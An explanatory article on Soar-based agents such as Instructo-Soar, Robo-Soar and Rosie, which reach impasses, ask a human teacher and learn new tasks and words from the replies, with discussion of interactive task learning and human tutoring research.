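# Agents that ask a human when their knowledge runs out: impasses, questions and interactive task learning

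## Background: impasses in Soar and learning tasks from a teacher

Some researchers build artificial agents that ask a human teacher when they do not know what to do next, learn from the answer and continue the task. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) gives a conversation between a teacher and one such agent, a simulated robot called Instructo-Soar. The teacher tells it, "Push the green button." The robot has no procedure for pushing anything, so it replies, "That's a new one. How do I do that?" The teacher sends it to the grey table and then tells it to move above the button. The robot cannot do this with its arm down and does not know that it must raise the arm first, so it asks again. The teacher supplies the missing step, has the robot lower its arm onto the button, and says the operation is finished. From then on, the robot can push the button on command without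 another lesson.

This behaviour comes from Soar, which is general-purpose software for building agents, and from knowledge that Huffman and Laird wrote on top of Soar for this one agent. Soar detects that the robot is stuck, and the added knowledge makes the robot respond by asking a question.

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes on which people can build many different agents. Its makers also intend it as a general theory of intelligence. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, contrasts such an architecture with an algorithm for one particular problem. Soar's architecture contains no knowledge of any task, and its code stays the same whether the agent flies a simulated fighter aircraft, solves Sudoku or drives a robot arm. Programmers add rules but, according to the Soar project's guide for beginners, never change how Soar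 creates states or learns. Work on Soar began in the early 1980s and continues. For example, *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes how to have language models write Soar rules from plain English.

### How a Soar agent chooses what to do

A Soar agent does everything by selecting and applying operators, one at a time. An operator is a unit of action or thought, such as turning left, adding two numbers, recalling a fact or saying a sentence. The agent's knowledge about operators consists of if-then rules. Some rules propose operators, some evaluate the proposals, and some apply the selected operator.

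Laird's example is a robot that has to build a tower of blocks at a given spot. Soar starts each cycle by taking in sensor data. One rule then fires once for every uncovered block that stands on another block, each time proposing an operator that moves that block to the table. Another rule rejects any proposal that would take a block off the tower. This rejection is one kind of preference. Other preferences rank one operator above another, or mark an operator as the best or worst available. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. A further rule, which matches only once that operator is selected, sends the command to the arm, and the cycle starts over.

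Soar fires all matching rules in parallel, so it has to choose only among operators. Laird says that real-time behaviour requires each cycle to take no more than about 50 milliseconds, and Soar stays within this limit even with millions of items in its long-term memories.

### When the rules do not settle the matter

All this assumes that someone has supplied a rule for each job. When the agent's knowledge does not determine which operator to select, or how to apply the selected one, the agent is at an impasse. A guest cooking in a friend's kitchen can run into every kind. If the stove will not light and the guest cannot think of anything to try, no rule proposes an operator. If any of three unmarked jars might hold the salt and there is no reason to open one before the others, several operators tie. If one recipe says it is better to start with the onions and another says it is better to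 start with the garlic, the preferences conflict. If the next line reads "temper the chocolate" and the guest does not know how, an operator has been selected but cannot be applied. The robot with the green button was at this last kind of impasse, because it had selected an operator for pushing but had no rules for carrying it out.

Laird counts four types of impasse in his glossary but three in his main text, where he groups ties and conflicts together. The Soar project's manual adds a rarer type, constraint failure, in which the rules require two operators at once, or both require and forbid the same one. Adding preferences can resolve a tie but not a constraint failure.

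Impasses can occur in normal operation. When a robot arm takes several cycles to finish a movement, the same operator stays selected. Soar registers this as an impasse, and the agent usually waits. Soar agents also use impasses to break large actions into smaller ones. For example, no rule directly carries out a robot's operator for fetching an object, so an impasse arises, and other rules propose finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning.

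An agent can also lack knowledge without reaching an impasse. In a Soar project exercise on the puzzle of measuring water with jugs, the program starts with a preference that declares the possible moves equally good, so Soar picks among them at random. Without that preference, the first decision ends in a tie impasse, even though the agent knows just as much about the puzzle as before.

### Substates, chunking and the three memories

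When Soar reaches an impasse, it creates a substate, a separate workspace in which the agent tries to find the missing knowledge. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the substate starts with a record of why the impasse arose and a link to the state above it. After a tie, for instance, it lists the tied operators. In the substate, the agent goes through the same cycle of proposing, selecting and applying operators, but uses them to resolve the impasse.

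The substate has its own preferences, so this work does not disturb the original task. It also has no direct access to the sensors or motors, and the agent acts on the outside world only through the topmost state. If a second impasse arises in the substate, Soar creates another substate below it. Once the agent can make the decision it was stuck on, Soar deletes the substate and keeps only the results, which are whatever the agent created there that connects to a state above.

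Chunking, Soar's learning process, turns the reasoning done in a substate into a rule that prevents the same impasse later. Whenever a substate yields a result, Soar traces back through the rules that produced it and collects the facts they relied on from the state above. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Suppose a robot has to choose between two blocks, simulates moving each one, and finds that only one move leads to the goal. The new rule will test the blocks' arrangement and the goal, but not the blocks' colour if no earlier rule tested it. The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires at once and there is no tie.

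The kind of rule Soar learns depends on the impasse. From a tie, it learns rules for choosing between operators. From an operator that the agent could not apply, it learns rules for applying it. Soar forms no rule when the agent decided by numerical estimates of reward, since the same reasoning might lead to a different result another time. It also learns nothing from an impasse that disappears before the agent resolves it. In the manual's example, a child throws one of two blocks out of the window while the agent is working out which one to move.

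The new rules go into procedural memory, which holds the agent's knowledge of how to do things. Semantic memory holds facts that do not depend on when the agent learned them, such as the layout of a building or the meaning of a word. Episodic memory holds snapshots of the agent's experience in chronological order, so the agent can look up and replay earlier events. Soar records episodes automatically, but the agent has to store facts in semantic memory deliberately. Working memory is a short-term store that holds the current situation, including the agent's perceptions and goals, for the rules to test.

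An agent that learns from a teacher uses all of these. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2012, reposted in 2025) describes a table-top robot whose semantic memory links the word "red" to an internal symbol for a region of colour space. The robot can look up the symbol from the word or the word from the symbol, which a single rule would not allow because rules run only from conditions to actions. Its episodic memory stores the teacher's instructions and the changes that followed each one, and the robot reviews them when it learns how to carry out a new verb.

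### Asking is the designer's choice

Soar itself creates the substate and learns from the results. According to the manual, the agent can do anything in the substate as long as it does so by applying operators. The manual's examples range from searching through the consequences of different choices to "asking an outside agent for advice". The agent's rules determine what it does.

A robot trying to reach a distant room faces a tie impasse if it has no rule for ranking the adjacent rooms it could enter first. How it resolves the tie depends on its knowledge. If it has a model of its own actions, it can simulate entering each room and compare the outcomes. If it has been that way before, it might recall the route. Other rules could make it choose at random when time is short. If its designer has written rules for composing questions and using the replies, it can ask its teacher.

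An agent's designer decides whether it asks by default when it does not know something; this behavior is not built into Soar. Huffman and Laird made that decision explicitly for Instructo-Soar. When it cannot explain to itself why an instruction works, and none of its other options looks appropriate, it defaults to asking the teacher to explain further.

In an agent of this kind, asking is a first-class response to an impasse, meaning that it is an ordinary step in the agent's reasoning, like recalling a fact or planning ahead, and that the agent learns from the result. The task stays pending in the state above while the agent is at the impasse, and the agent can use the reply to continue. By contrast, a program that prints an error message when it receives an unknown command drops the request and leaves the user to work out what was missing. If the user types the same command again later,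 the program prints the same message.

*A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) describes a robot that is told to "store the blue cylinder" but doesn't know the verb "store". It asks what the goal is and is told that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry closed. It doesn't know how to achieve this, so it reaches an impasse and asks for an action. Told to open the pantry, it does so, finds the goal still unmet, reaches another impasse and asks again, continuing until the goal is met. It then uses the whole episode to build rules for storing things.

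Parts of this arrangement are common in newer systems, but the full combination seems to be rare. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for language-model agents and forty-two more specialised recent systems. They found none that combines an impasse of a definite type, a protected workspace, a result returned to the original task and a rule compiled from it. Their classification is provisional and relies on a single coder, so borderline cases could be reclassified. They do not argue that the full combination would improve performance, and this remains untested.

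### Interactive task learning

These robots belong to a research programme called interactive task learning. *Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017), an article that grew out of a 2014 workshop, defines it as learning in which an agent actively tries to acquire the definition of a task, and not only greater skill at it, through natural interaction with a human teacher. The definition is what the agent needs to attempt the task at all. For a board game, it includes the pieces, legal moves, losing positions and goal.

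They illustrate the difference with chess. A program that plays in a computer simulation can receive a list of legal moves at every turn, and the simulation detects when the game is over. The program can play a legal game by choosing moves at random. With practice it may play well, but it still won't have learned the rules in a form it could pass on. An agent with a physical board has to determine for itself when it may castle and when it has lost.

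In reinforcement learning, the task is usually given in advance, and the program tries actions repeatedly and comes to favour those that earn high rewards. Wray, Taatgen and colleagues, in *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, don't count DeepMind's Atari-playing program as interactive task learning because it learned from the games alone and had no exchange with another agent. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to classify new data, often needs many examples. Laird, Mohan and colleagues, in *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, add that the learner has little control over what training it receives. An interactive learner gets far less data, but the teacher chooses each piece to address what the learner lacks, and the learner can ask for more. It also has to learn from each exchange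 immediately, because human teachers have limited patience.

For these reasons the 2017 article concludes that deep learning and reinforcement learning are not the core methods for the field. That conclusion was based on the methods of its time. Large language models, which are trained by deep learning on enormous collections of text, can now often carry out a new task from a single description. The contrast still applies to how developers train these models, but much less to what the trained models can do.

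Researchers disagree about what the field covers. Laird, Mohan and colleagues quote a broader definition by Mitchell and others, which covers any process by which an agent improves at a task through experience that includes communicating with other agents. A chess program that already knew the rules and improved under a coach would seem to meet that definition but not the 2017 one. Some of Wray's co-authors would add that the teacher must be trying to speed up the learning. An agent that asks how to do an unfamiliar task falls within the field on any of these views.

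The main examples of agents that ask at an impasse are two Soar agents, Instructo-Soar and Rosie. Instructo-Soar, which Scott Huffman developed in the early 1990s, controls a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. It starts with a set of primitive actions and uses English instructions to learn new procedures and facts about its world, such as what turns on the light. Rosie, its successor, controlled the table-top robot that learned "red" and "store", and has since run on mobile robots and in simulations. Teachers have taught it deliveries, patrols and more than 60 games and puzzles.

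## When the agent asks, and when it tries something else first

Instructo-Soar asks its teacher when it gets stuck, but some learning apprentices of the 1980s asked much more often. A learning apprentice is a program that acquires a skill by working alongside an expert. Huffman and Laird describe two, LEAP and DISCIPLE, which presented each step of their reasoning to the expert, who approved or changed it.

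### Checking every step or waiting for an impasse

An expert who checks every step has to review the correct ones too. If a task has ten steps and the agent performs it twenty times, the expert gives 200 verdicts, even if the agent made its last mistake on the first run. An agent that asks only at an impasse might ask ten questions on the first run if it knew none of the steps, and none on the other nineteen if it learned from the answers.

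Huffman and Laird see an advantage in waiting for an impasse, which is that the agent becomes more autonomous and needs less instruction as it learns. They argue this from how the agent works, and their experiments did not compare the two triggers. They also point out a drawback. A robot that makes two trips when one would be enough never gets stuck, so it never asks for a better way.

A teacher could catch such things by speaking up unprompted, but Instructo-Soar's teacher cannot break in with "No! Don't push that button!" An interruption might change the agent's knowledge partway through its reasoning and make that reasoning invalid. Huffman and Laird knew of no instructable system that fully handled this problem, though they had recently added a simple form of interruption to a newer version of theirs. In human lessons, both teachers and students start exchanges. Huffman and Laird cite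 a 1988 study by Emihovich and Miller of lessons in the programming language Logo. Teachers started most of the exchanges early on, and students started more as they learned, then fewer again once they had mastered the task.

Instructo-Soar also keeps some of the checking that LEAP and DISCIPLE did. It doesn't need approval to act, but it seeks approval for almost everything it guesses. After its first lesson in picking up a block, it lists the conditions that it has guessed define success, and the teacher can strike out any that don't matter, such as standing at the yellow table. It also asks the teacher which method to use when it has learned more than one, such as picking up a metal block with its gripper or with a magnet. The teacher may have to repeat the preference at every step, because the agent stores each step as a separate rule.

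Huffman and Laird concede that human students ask for much less confirmation, and instead jump to conclusions and revise them later. In 1995, Pearson and Huffman built a successor that works more like this. It accepts reasonable guesses without asking and corrects them when an action fails.

### When an instruction makes no sense to the agent

The agent may also have a question about an instruction it has just received. Instructo-Soar tries to work out why each instruction is a good one, because an instruction it has only memorised helps only when exactly the same situation recurs. It simulates the instructed step on an internal copy of the situation, adds whatever it knows about the steps that follow, and checks whether it reaches the goal. If it does, the simulation shows which features of the situation mattered, and chunking builds a general rule from them. If it doesn't, the agent is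 missing some piece of knowledge, but the failed simulation doesn't show which piece, or whether the agent is likely to learn it later.

Huffman and Laird list four things a learner can do at this point. It can delay the explanation, guess the missing piece, ask for further instruction, or abandon the explanation and learn from the instruction in a cruder way. Earlier programs responded in a fixed way. Porter and Kibler's PET delayed the explanation, while Pazzani's OCCAM always guessed first and abandoned the explanation if the guess failed. Instructo-Soar chooses its response based on the type of instruction and its place in the conversation.

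In the middle of a lesson, the agent puts off explaining steps it doesn't yet understand. For example, a teacher who wants it to pick up a red block starts by sending it to the yellow table. The agent can't explain how this helps, since it doesn't yet know what "pick up" is supposed to achieve or which steps come next. The teacher will presumably supply both by the end of the lesson, so the agent obeys, memorises the step and explains it afterwards.

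The agent guesses when the wording narrows down what is missing. If the teacher says "To turn on the light, push the red button", the agent simulates pushing the button. The light stays off in the simulation because the agent knows of no connection between the two. But the instruction mentions only one action and implies that this action produces the result. DiEugenio found in 1993 that this is true of 95% of the instructions of this form that people naturally produce. So the agent guesses that pushing the button turns on the light, and asks the teacher to confirm.

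The agent stops trying to explain a lesson when the missing knowledge could be anywhere. To test this, Huffman and Laird removed some of the agent's knowledge about the effects of its actions, so that it no longer knew that closing its hand around a block meant holding the block. They then taught it to pick one up. When it simulated the whole lesson afterwards, the block stayed on the table, and any of the steps could have been the cause. The agent therefore gave up on explaining and used rules of thumb to guess when each step was appropriate. The rules it learned this way were worse. For example, it learned to go to the table where the block was, but not that the block had to be small enough for its gripper. The teacher could correct such a rule only after noticing the omission.

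If none of these responses seems appropriate, the agent asks. In Huffman and Laird's sample conversation, the teacher says "Never grasp red blocks" and the agent replies "Why not?" The teacher explains that red blocks are explosive.

They work through the same case with green blocks to show what happens inside the agent. A prohibition doesn't specify a goal, so the agent uses a permanent goal that its designers called "maintaining happiness". It expects grasping a green block to have a bad outcome, but finds nothing wrong when it simulates the grasp, so it asks why. When it hears that green blocks are explosive, it can complete the explanation, because it already knows that touching an explosive object may set it off. It learns not to grasp anything explosive, so if the teacher later mentions that blue blocks are explosive, the agent will avoid grasping them without a second prohibition.

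The teacher can also answer "Trust me". The agent then assumes that holding a green block is bad in itself and learns a rule about green blocks only. This guess is so cautious that the agent doesn't ask the teacher to confirm it. In Huffman and Laird's general account, a teacher's refusal to explain is a reason for the agent to abandon the explanation, but here the agent guesses instead, because the prohibition concerns a single action.

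As evidence that the conversation is a good guide, they offer worked examples like these and a scenario of 100 instructions. They did not measure whether choosing by context works better than trying the options in a fixed order.

The four options apply when the agent is trying to understand an instruction. When Instructo-Soar doesn't know how to continue a task, it always asks. For example, the robot asked what to do when it could not move above the button because its arm was down. It knew how to raise its arm and could have found the answer by simulating its few actions. Huffman and Laird acknowledge that search would have been easy in such a case, though it could take a lot of computation in others. They made the agent ask because they had built it to study instruction. The design allows search, and they expected that adding it would reduce the need for instruction.

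### Earlier Soar agents that checked their advice

Two earlier Soar projects, which Huffman and Laird cite as forerunners, combined asking with search. *Learning General Search Control from Outside Guidance* (Golding, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) describes an agent that takes either direct advice or a practice problem that illustrates a useful idea. The agent solved simple algebraic equations with one unknown, according to *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987). It knew the permitted operations but often asked for help because it could not tell which to use next.

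When a person told the agent which operation to use, it first checked that the advice was correct. This reversed the roles in LEAP, where the expert checked the program's steps. Checking protected the agent from bad advice and let it work out when the advice applied, so that it learned a general rule. If the person gave it a simpler equation instead, the agent solved that one by brute-force search or with further advice. What it learned carried over to the harder equation, provided the person had chosen a suitable example.

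The other project was Robo-Soar, which controlled a real robot arm with a camera above its work area. In *Learning in Tele-autonomous Systems using Soar*, Laird, Yager and colleagues gave it the task of lining up small, scattered blocks. The researchers wanted the robot to solve simple problems without help, with people giving guidance only when the robot needed it or when they chose to.

When several operators tied, Robo-Soar waited for a person to suggest one. If a suggestion came, it simulated that operator first to check that it led to the goal. If none came, it picked an operator at random to simulate and kept searching until it found a solution. Even with advice, it built its new rules from the simulation, so a person's help mainly saved time on problems that the robot could simulate correctly.

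Robo-Soar could not use search to work out how to lift triangular blocks. Its gripper could lift one only by the vertical faces, but its designers had written its knowledge with cubes in mind, and its simulations ignored which way the block was facing. The robot closed its gripper on the sloping sides, lifted its arm and found the block still on the table. Because every simulation contained the same mistake, the robot would have repeated the failed grasp indefinitely without new knowledge.

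Laird and Yager's team solved this by making the robot stop relying on its own knowledge after a failure. Robo-Soar normally asked for help at ordinary impasses, but after a detected error it reviewed every decision with a person until the person signalled that the problem was fixed. It forced an impasse at each decision by proposing a dummy operator with contradictory preferences, which marked it as both better and worse than all the others. The person could then indicate which operator was wrong and which features of the scene made it wrong. In this case, the gripper did not line up with the visible edge along the top of the block, and the robot learned to rotate its gripper first. *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance* (Laird, Hucka and colleagues, 1990) presents a general technique of this kind, again with real blocks and a robot arm.

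### Asking first or searching first

Asking first makes the most sense when the agent could not work out the answer from what it already knows. Instructo-Soar, for example, could not have learned by simulation that red blocks explode. A robot could find out by experiment, but Laird and Yager's team warn that this can be slow and possibly dangerous. Even when the agent has all the knowledge it needs, the number of action sequences it may have to consider grows quickly with the length of the task.

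Asking also makes teaching easier. Huffman (1994) points out in *Instructable Autonomous Agents* that a teacher can give whatever command seems right without keeping track of what the agent already knows, because the agent will ask about anything unfamiliar. The teacher can also divide the task up in different ways. Huffman and Laird counted more than 100 different sequences of instructions that could teach a procedure of six basic actions, and more than 400 for one of seven. Wertsch observed in 1979 that adults teach children in a similar way, giving directions that the child doesn't understand and then guiding the child through them.

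Searching first helps when the teacher is busy, absent or far away. Robo-Soar's designers had remote robots in mind, which must do more for themselves because of the long delay between the operator's instructions and the robot's actions. Search also spares the teacher easy questions, like the one about the lowered arm. Later Soar agents can also consult a language model before they turn to the teacher.

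The choice also depends on how often the agent will use the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking takes 2 minutes, a guess is wrong 30% of the time, and each use of a wrong guess wastes 5 minutes. If the agent needs the answer only once, guessing wastes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes on average, which is less than the 2 minutes needed to ask. If it will use the same guess ten times, guessing wastes 10 × 1.5 = 15 minutes on average, while asking still takes 2. In general, asking saves time when the number of uses, multiplied by the chance of error and the time each error wastes, exceeds the time needed to ask. Here, that happens from the second use onwards.

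The calculation assumes that the teacher's answer is correct, that the agent remembers it, that guessing takes no time, and that a minute of the teacher's time counts the same as a minute of the robot's. It also assumes that the agent never corrects a wrong guess, which accounts for most of the 15 minutes. If the agent notices its first error and then asks, it loses 5 + 2 = 7 minutes in the 30% of cases where it guessed wrong, or 2.1 minutes on average, however many more times it uses the answer.

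| Times the agent uses the answer | Ask at the start | Guess and never correct it | Guess, then ask after an error if the answer is needed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 min | 1.5 min | 1.5 min |
| 2 | 2 min | 3 min | 2.1 min |
| 10 | 2 min | 15 min | 2.1 min |

An agent that reliably notices its mistakes therefore loses little by guessing, as long as the mistakes are quick to fix. If a wrong guess could break the arm and waste an hour, the agent would lose 18 minutes on average by guessing, even for a single use.

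Search takes computing time, and it lowers the chance of error only if the agent's model of the world is accurate. Robo-Soar's model was accurate for cubes but not for triangular blocks, and the robot could not tell the difference until it failed. None of these Soar agents estimated its own chance of error or weighed it against the burden of asking a question.

### Impasses in human tutoring

Research on human students offers some support for waiting until the learner is stuck. *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (VanLehn, Siler and colleagues, 2003) analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring, in which two experienced tutors worked with 42 university students. Each student took a test, solved five problems with a tutor's help and then retook the test. The tutor sat in another room, watched a copy of the student's screen and talked to the student by phone.

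The researchers looked at principles that a student had failed to use on the first test, such as the rule that an object slowing down accelerates in the direction opposite to its motion. They counted a principle as learned if the student used it on the second test. They also recorded whether the student had reached an impasse over it during tutoring. They defined an impasse as getting stuck, making an error, or giving a correct answer with signs of doubt.

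Students learned the principle in 33 of the 62 cases with an impasse, but in only 5 of the 33 cases without one. In the cases without an impasse, either the tutor had applied the principle before the student could try, or the student had applied it correctly without hesitation. The tutors' explanations seemed to matter surprisingly little. VanLehn and his co-authors suggest that tutors should let students reach an impasse, then prompt them to find and explain the right step, and explain it themselves only if that fails.

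Impasses were associated with learning in these results, but they may not have caused it. Almost all the cases without an impasse involved two of the four principles in this comparison. For one of those two, the wording of the problem practically gave the answer away, so students could get it right without understanding why. The researchers had to leave out a fifth principle because the test didn't measure what the tutors had taught. They also note well-documented cases of people learning without any sign of an impasse.

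The likely reason for the effect in people does not apply to Soar. LearnLab's *Impasse*, a reference page from a learning-research centre, notes that researchers think impasses motivate students to seek knowledge and correct their mistakes. A Soar agent needs no motivation, because chunking is automatic. Machines can also learn without impasses, as DeepMind's Atari-playing program did. Letting the learner try first may still suit a machine, but the reason would be to save the teacher's time.

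Many of the events that the study counts as impasses would also not stop a Soar agent. Across the four principles, the researchers' counts add up to 46 errors, 11 cases where the student was stuck and 5 where the student was right but unsure. The tutors pointed out every error that the student had not already noticed, much as the experts who worked with LEAP and DISCIPLE did. A learner that spoke up only when it was stuck or unsure would have spoken up in about 16 of the 62 cases.

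## How the agent forms a question and uses the reply

If a robot reports only that it is stuck, its teacher has to work out what it is missing. Mohan and colleagues, who taught the table-top version of Rosie to "store the blue cylinder", split the problem of asking a more useful question into three parts: when to ask, what to ask, and how to combine the reply with what the agent already knows. They approach all three by having the agent examine its own knowledge in the substate that follows an impasse.

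### When to ask

When Rosie meets an unfamiliar verb, it tries to carry out the command before it asks a question. If the teacher says to store the blue cylinder, Rosie parses the sentence with its built-in English grammar and searches semantic memory for an entry that has the verb "store" and a direct object. It finds none, so it creates an entry for a new task, with an empty slot for the object to store, and links the entry to a new operator. It then puts the blue cylinder in the slot and tries to apply the operator as if the task were familiar.

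To apply the operator, Rosie first needs a goal description, which states what must be true in the world when the task is finished. The new entry has none, so Rosie asks for the goal. The teacher explains what to achieve but not how, so Rosie reaches an impasse and asks for one action at a time until the goal is met.

Mohan and Laird print a full lesson of this kind, involving a red cylinder, in *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction*. Rosie asks one question about the goal and four about actions. The teacher tells it to open the pantry, move the cylinder there and close the pantry. When Rosie asks again what to do, the teacher says the task is done. Rosie can also recognise on its own that it has reached a goal.

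In the blue-cylinder model, which dates from 2013 according to Soar's *Publications* page, Rosie asks whenever it has no rule for the next step. The version that Mohan and Laird described a year later first simulates sequences of the actions it knows, up to a length that its designers set, and asks for an action only if no sequence reaches the goal. With the limit set to four, it worked out the whole procedure for storing an object without asking for any actions.

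The agent still had to ask for the goal, because a simulation can show whether a sequence of actions leads to a closed pantry with a cylinder inside, but not whether that is what the teacher means by "store". The limit on search was also a fixed number, and Mohan and Laird hoped a later version would instead compare the expected effort of searching with the effort of asking for help.

### Working out what to ask

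When Instructo-Soar failed to explain a lesson to itself, it often could not tell which piece of knowledge was missing. Rosie can tell more easily because each task entry has separate places for the verb and its objects, the goal, and the actions that may help reach it. Rules in procedural memory choose among those actions. Rosie consults these in a fixed order, so the step that fails indicates what is missing. If it cannot retrieve a goal, it asks for one. If it has a goal but neither its rules nor its search supplies an action, it asks for an action.

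Agents ask other questions about unfamiliar words. Rosie, the table-top robot that Mohan and colleagues described in 2012, starts out knowing that objects have a colour, a size and a shape, but knows no words for particular colours, sizes or shapes. If the teacher mentions an orange triangle, Rosie asks which of the three properties "orange" describes. Rosie has a separate classifier for each property, which sorts camera data into categories, and uses the answer to choose which classifier to train. The teacher then points out an orange object as an example.

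An example alone would not have been enough. If the only orange object on the table were a triangle, Rosie could not tell whether "orange" was a colour or a shape. Nothing in the agent favours the usual meaning of a word, so a teacher could teach it "red" as the name of a shape.

To learn a term such as "left of", Rosie needs to see two objects in that arrangement. It records how they line up along each of three axes and how far apart they are. The meaning it learns from a single example can be too narrow. If the example shows a square to the left of a circle and directly in line with it, Rosie treats the alignment as part of the meaning until it sees examples with the square nearer the front or back of the table.

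Games need definitions of legal moves as well as goals. In the 2013 model, Rosie asked for these through a fixed series of questions. One of Mohan and colleagues' examples is the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight tiles around a three-by-three grid with one empty space. Rosie asks for the verb that goes with a legal move, and the teacher answers "move". It asks for a parameter, an object or place involved in the move, and the teacher answers "a block". It then asks for a condition on that parameter, and the teacher answers "the block is in 3", where 3 stands for the third parameter, the block's present location. The teacher says "finished" when there is nothing to add.

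The form makes replies easy for Rosie to interpret, because it is always clear which blank a reply fills. It also requires the teacher to think in numbered parameters. *VAL* (2023), a paper about a task-learning system that uses a GPT language model to interpret what the teacher says, reprints a tic-tac-toe lesson in this style as an example of rigid interaction. The teacher's lines include "move 1 to 2".

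Rosie's questions had by then become more selective. *Learning General and Efficient Representations of Novel Games Through Interactive Instruction* (Kirk and Laird, 2016) compares the old style with a new one, in which the teacher states a whole rule in one sentence and Rosie asks only about the words it cannot interpret. For the 8-puzzle, the teacher explains that a block can move to a clear location if the block is on an adjacent location. Rosie replies that it doesn't know the concept "adjacent", and the teacher defines it as next to but not diagonal. In the tic-tac-toe lesson, Rosie already has a meaning for "clear" from an earlier task, so it asks a confirmation question, in which the agent proposes an answer and the teacher accepts or rejects it. Rosie asks whether "clear" means that the location is not below a block, and the teacher says yes.

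Rosie finds out which words it cannot interpret by testing the teacher's sentence against a real example. *Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (Kirk and Laird, 2019) shows how this works for the goal of tic-tac-toe. The teacher sets up a board on which red has won, then says that the goal is for three of the captured locations to be in a line. Rosie breaks the sentence into conditions and arranges them in a tree, so that each condition works on the results of those below it.

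"Captured" is the lowest condition that Rosie cannot satisfy, so it asks about that word first. The teacher says that a location is captured if it is below a red block. Rosie finds four such locations on the board, numbered 1, 4, 7 and 9, and forms the four possible groups of three. To choose among the groups, it asks for a definition of "in a line", then uses the teacher's answer to pick out 1, 4 and 7. The whole description now matches something on the board, so Rosie stops asking. The procedure calls itself for each undefined word, so Rosie would also ask about any unknown word in a definition.

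The test can also pass for the wrong reason. If an old definition of a word happens to fit the board, Rosie uses it without asking, even if the teacher meant something else.

Sometimes more than one definition the agent has already learned could apply. Before learning Frogs and Toads, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, Rosie had learned from one game that a clear location has nothing on it and from another that a clear location has no mark written on it. When the teacher says that a toad may move left onto a clear location, Rosie works out which moves each meaning allows on the current board. The first meaning allows one move, and the second allows two because it counts an occupied location as clear. Rosie asks, "How many actions are present two or one?" The teacher answers that there is one, so Rosie keeps the first meaning.

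This is a good question because the teacher can answer it by looking at the board, without knowing which definitions Rosie has stored. When both meanings allow the same moves, Rosie compares the parts of the rule instead. For a toad's jump over a frog, it asked whether there was one clear location or five. If both meanings give the same count for every part, which can happen on a symmetrical board, it asks the teacher to set up another example. Kirk and Laird support this method with a few worked cases. They could not script a larger test of ambiguous words because they could not predict what Rosie would ask.

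The table gathers the main kinds of question from these versions of Rosie.

| What Rosie lacks | What it asks | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of an object word, such as "orange" | Whether the word describes a colour, a size or a shape | A symbol for the word and a classifier to train with examples |
| The meaning of a spatial word, such as "in" | For an example of the relation | A combination of alignments and distances |
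| The goal of a task | "What is the goal of the task?" | Conditions it can check in the world |
| The next step towards a goal | "What action should I take next?" | An action to carry out now and add to the task's entry |
| A legal move in a game (2013) | For the verb, the parameters and the conditions on each | A test for when the move is legal |
| A word in a game rule, such as "adjacent" (2016) | For a definition of that word | A new concept built from relations it already knows |
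| A way to choose between two known meanings (2019) | How many moves or locations of a certain kind the teacher sees | The meaning that fits the current task |

### Fitting the reply into what the agent knows

Replies are often fragments. If Rosie asks what type of attribute red is, the teacher may answer just "a color". Rosie can treat this as equivalent to "red is a color" because it interprets the words as a reply to its own question (Mohan, Kirk and colleagues, 2015, *Agent Requirements for Effective and Efficient Task-Oriented Dialog*).

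Before Rosie asks a question, it writes a summary in the substate of why it got stuck, with a link to the unfinished piece of knowledge. In the blue-cylinder lesson, the summary for the goal question links to the new entry for "store". When the reply comes, Rosie turns it into two conditions, that the cylinder is in the pantry and that the pantry is closed, and follows the link to attach them to the entry. It ties the first condition to the slot for the object, not to the blue cylinder, so the same goal will apply to whatever the teacher next wants to store.

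When Rosie asks for an action and the teacher says to open the pantry, Rosie opens it and adds this action to those listed under "store". It later uses this list to build its rules for storing things.

A single link is not enough when a reply contains words Rosie doesn't know, because Rosie then has to ask about that reply while keeping track of both questions. Its method is adapted from research on human conversation by Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner, who analysed dialogue as a hierarchy of segments, each with its own purpose. A segment's purpose might be to learn a verb, obtain a goal or learn what a word refers to. Rosie keeps its open segments in a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items only at the top. It works on the top segment, removes it once it has served its purpose, and returns to the one below.

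Mohan and colleagues show the stack partway through a lesson in which the teacher tells Rosie to store an orange triangle. Rosie did not know "orange", "store" or "in" at the start. It has already dealt with "orange", so that segment is no longer on the stack. It has also asked for the goal of "store", and the reply contained "in". Three segments are now open.

| Position in the stack | Purpose of the segment | When Rosie can close it |
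|---|---|---|
| Top | Learn the preposition "in" | When it has learned the relation from the teacher |
| Middle | Obtain the goal of "store" | When it can turn the teacher's description into conditions |
| Bottom | Learn the verb "store" | When it has reached the goal with the teacher's help |

After the teacher shows Rosie what "in" means, Rosie stores the relation in semantic memory and removes the top segment. It can now interpret the goal, so it adds the goal to the entry for "store" and removes the goal's segment too. The verb's segment remains, and Rosie opens a new segment above it for each action that it has to request. If the teacher suggests an action that Rosie doesn't know, such as "move", Rosie learns that task before it returns to storing the triangle. When one sentence contains several unknown words, Rosie deals with them one at a time and then interprets the original sentence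 again, so the teacher does not need to repeat it.

This is why a teacher can cover the material in almost any order. One teacher might teach "orange", then "in", and then give the command to store the triangle. If another starts with the command, Rosie puts it aside unfinished, asks about the words as it needs them, and ends up with the same knowledge. As with Instructo-Soar, the teacher doesn't have to keep track of what the agent knows.

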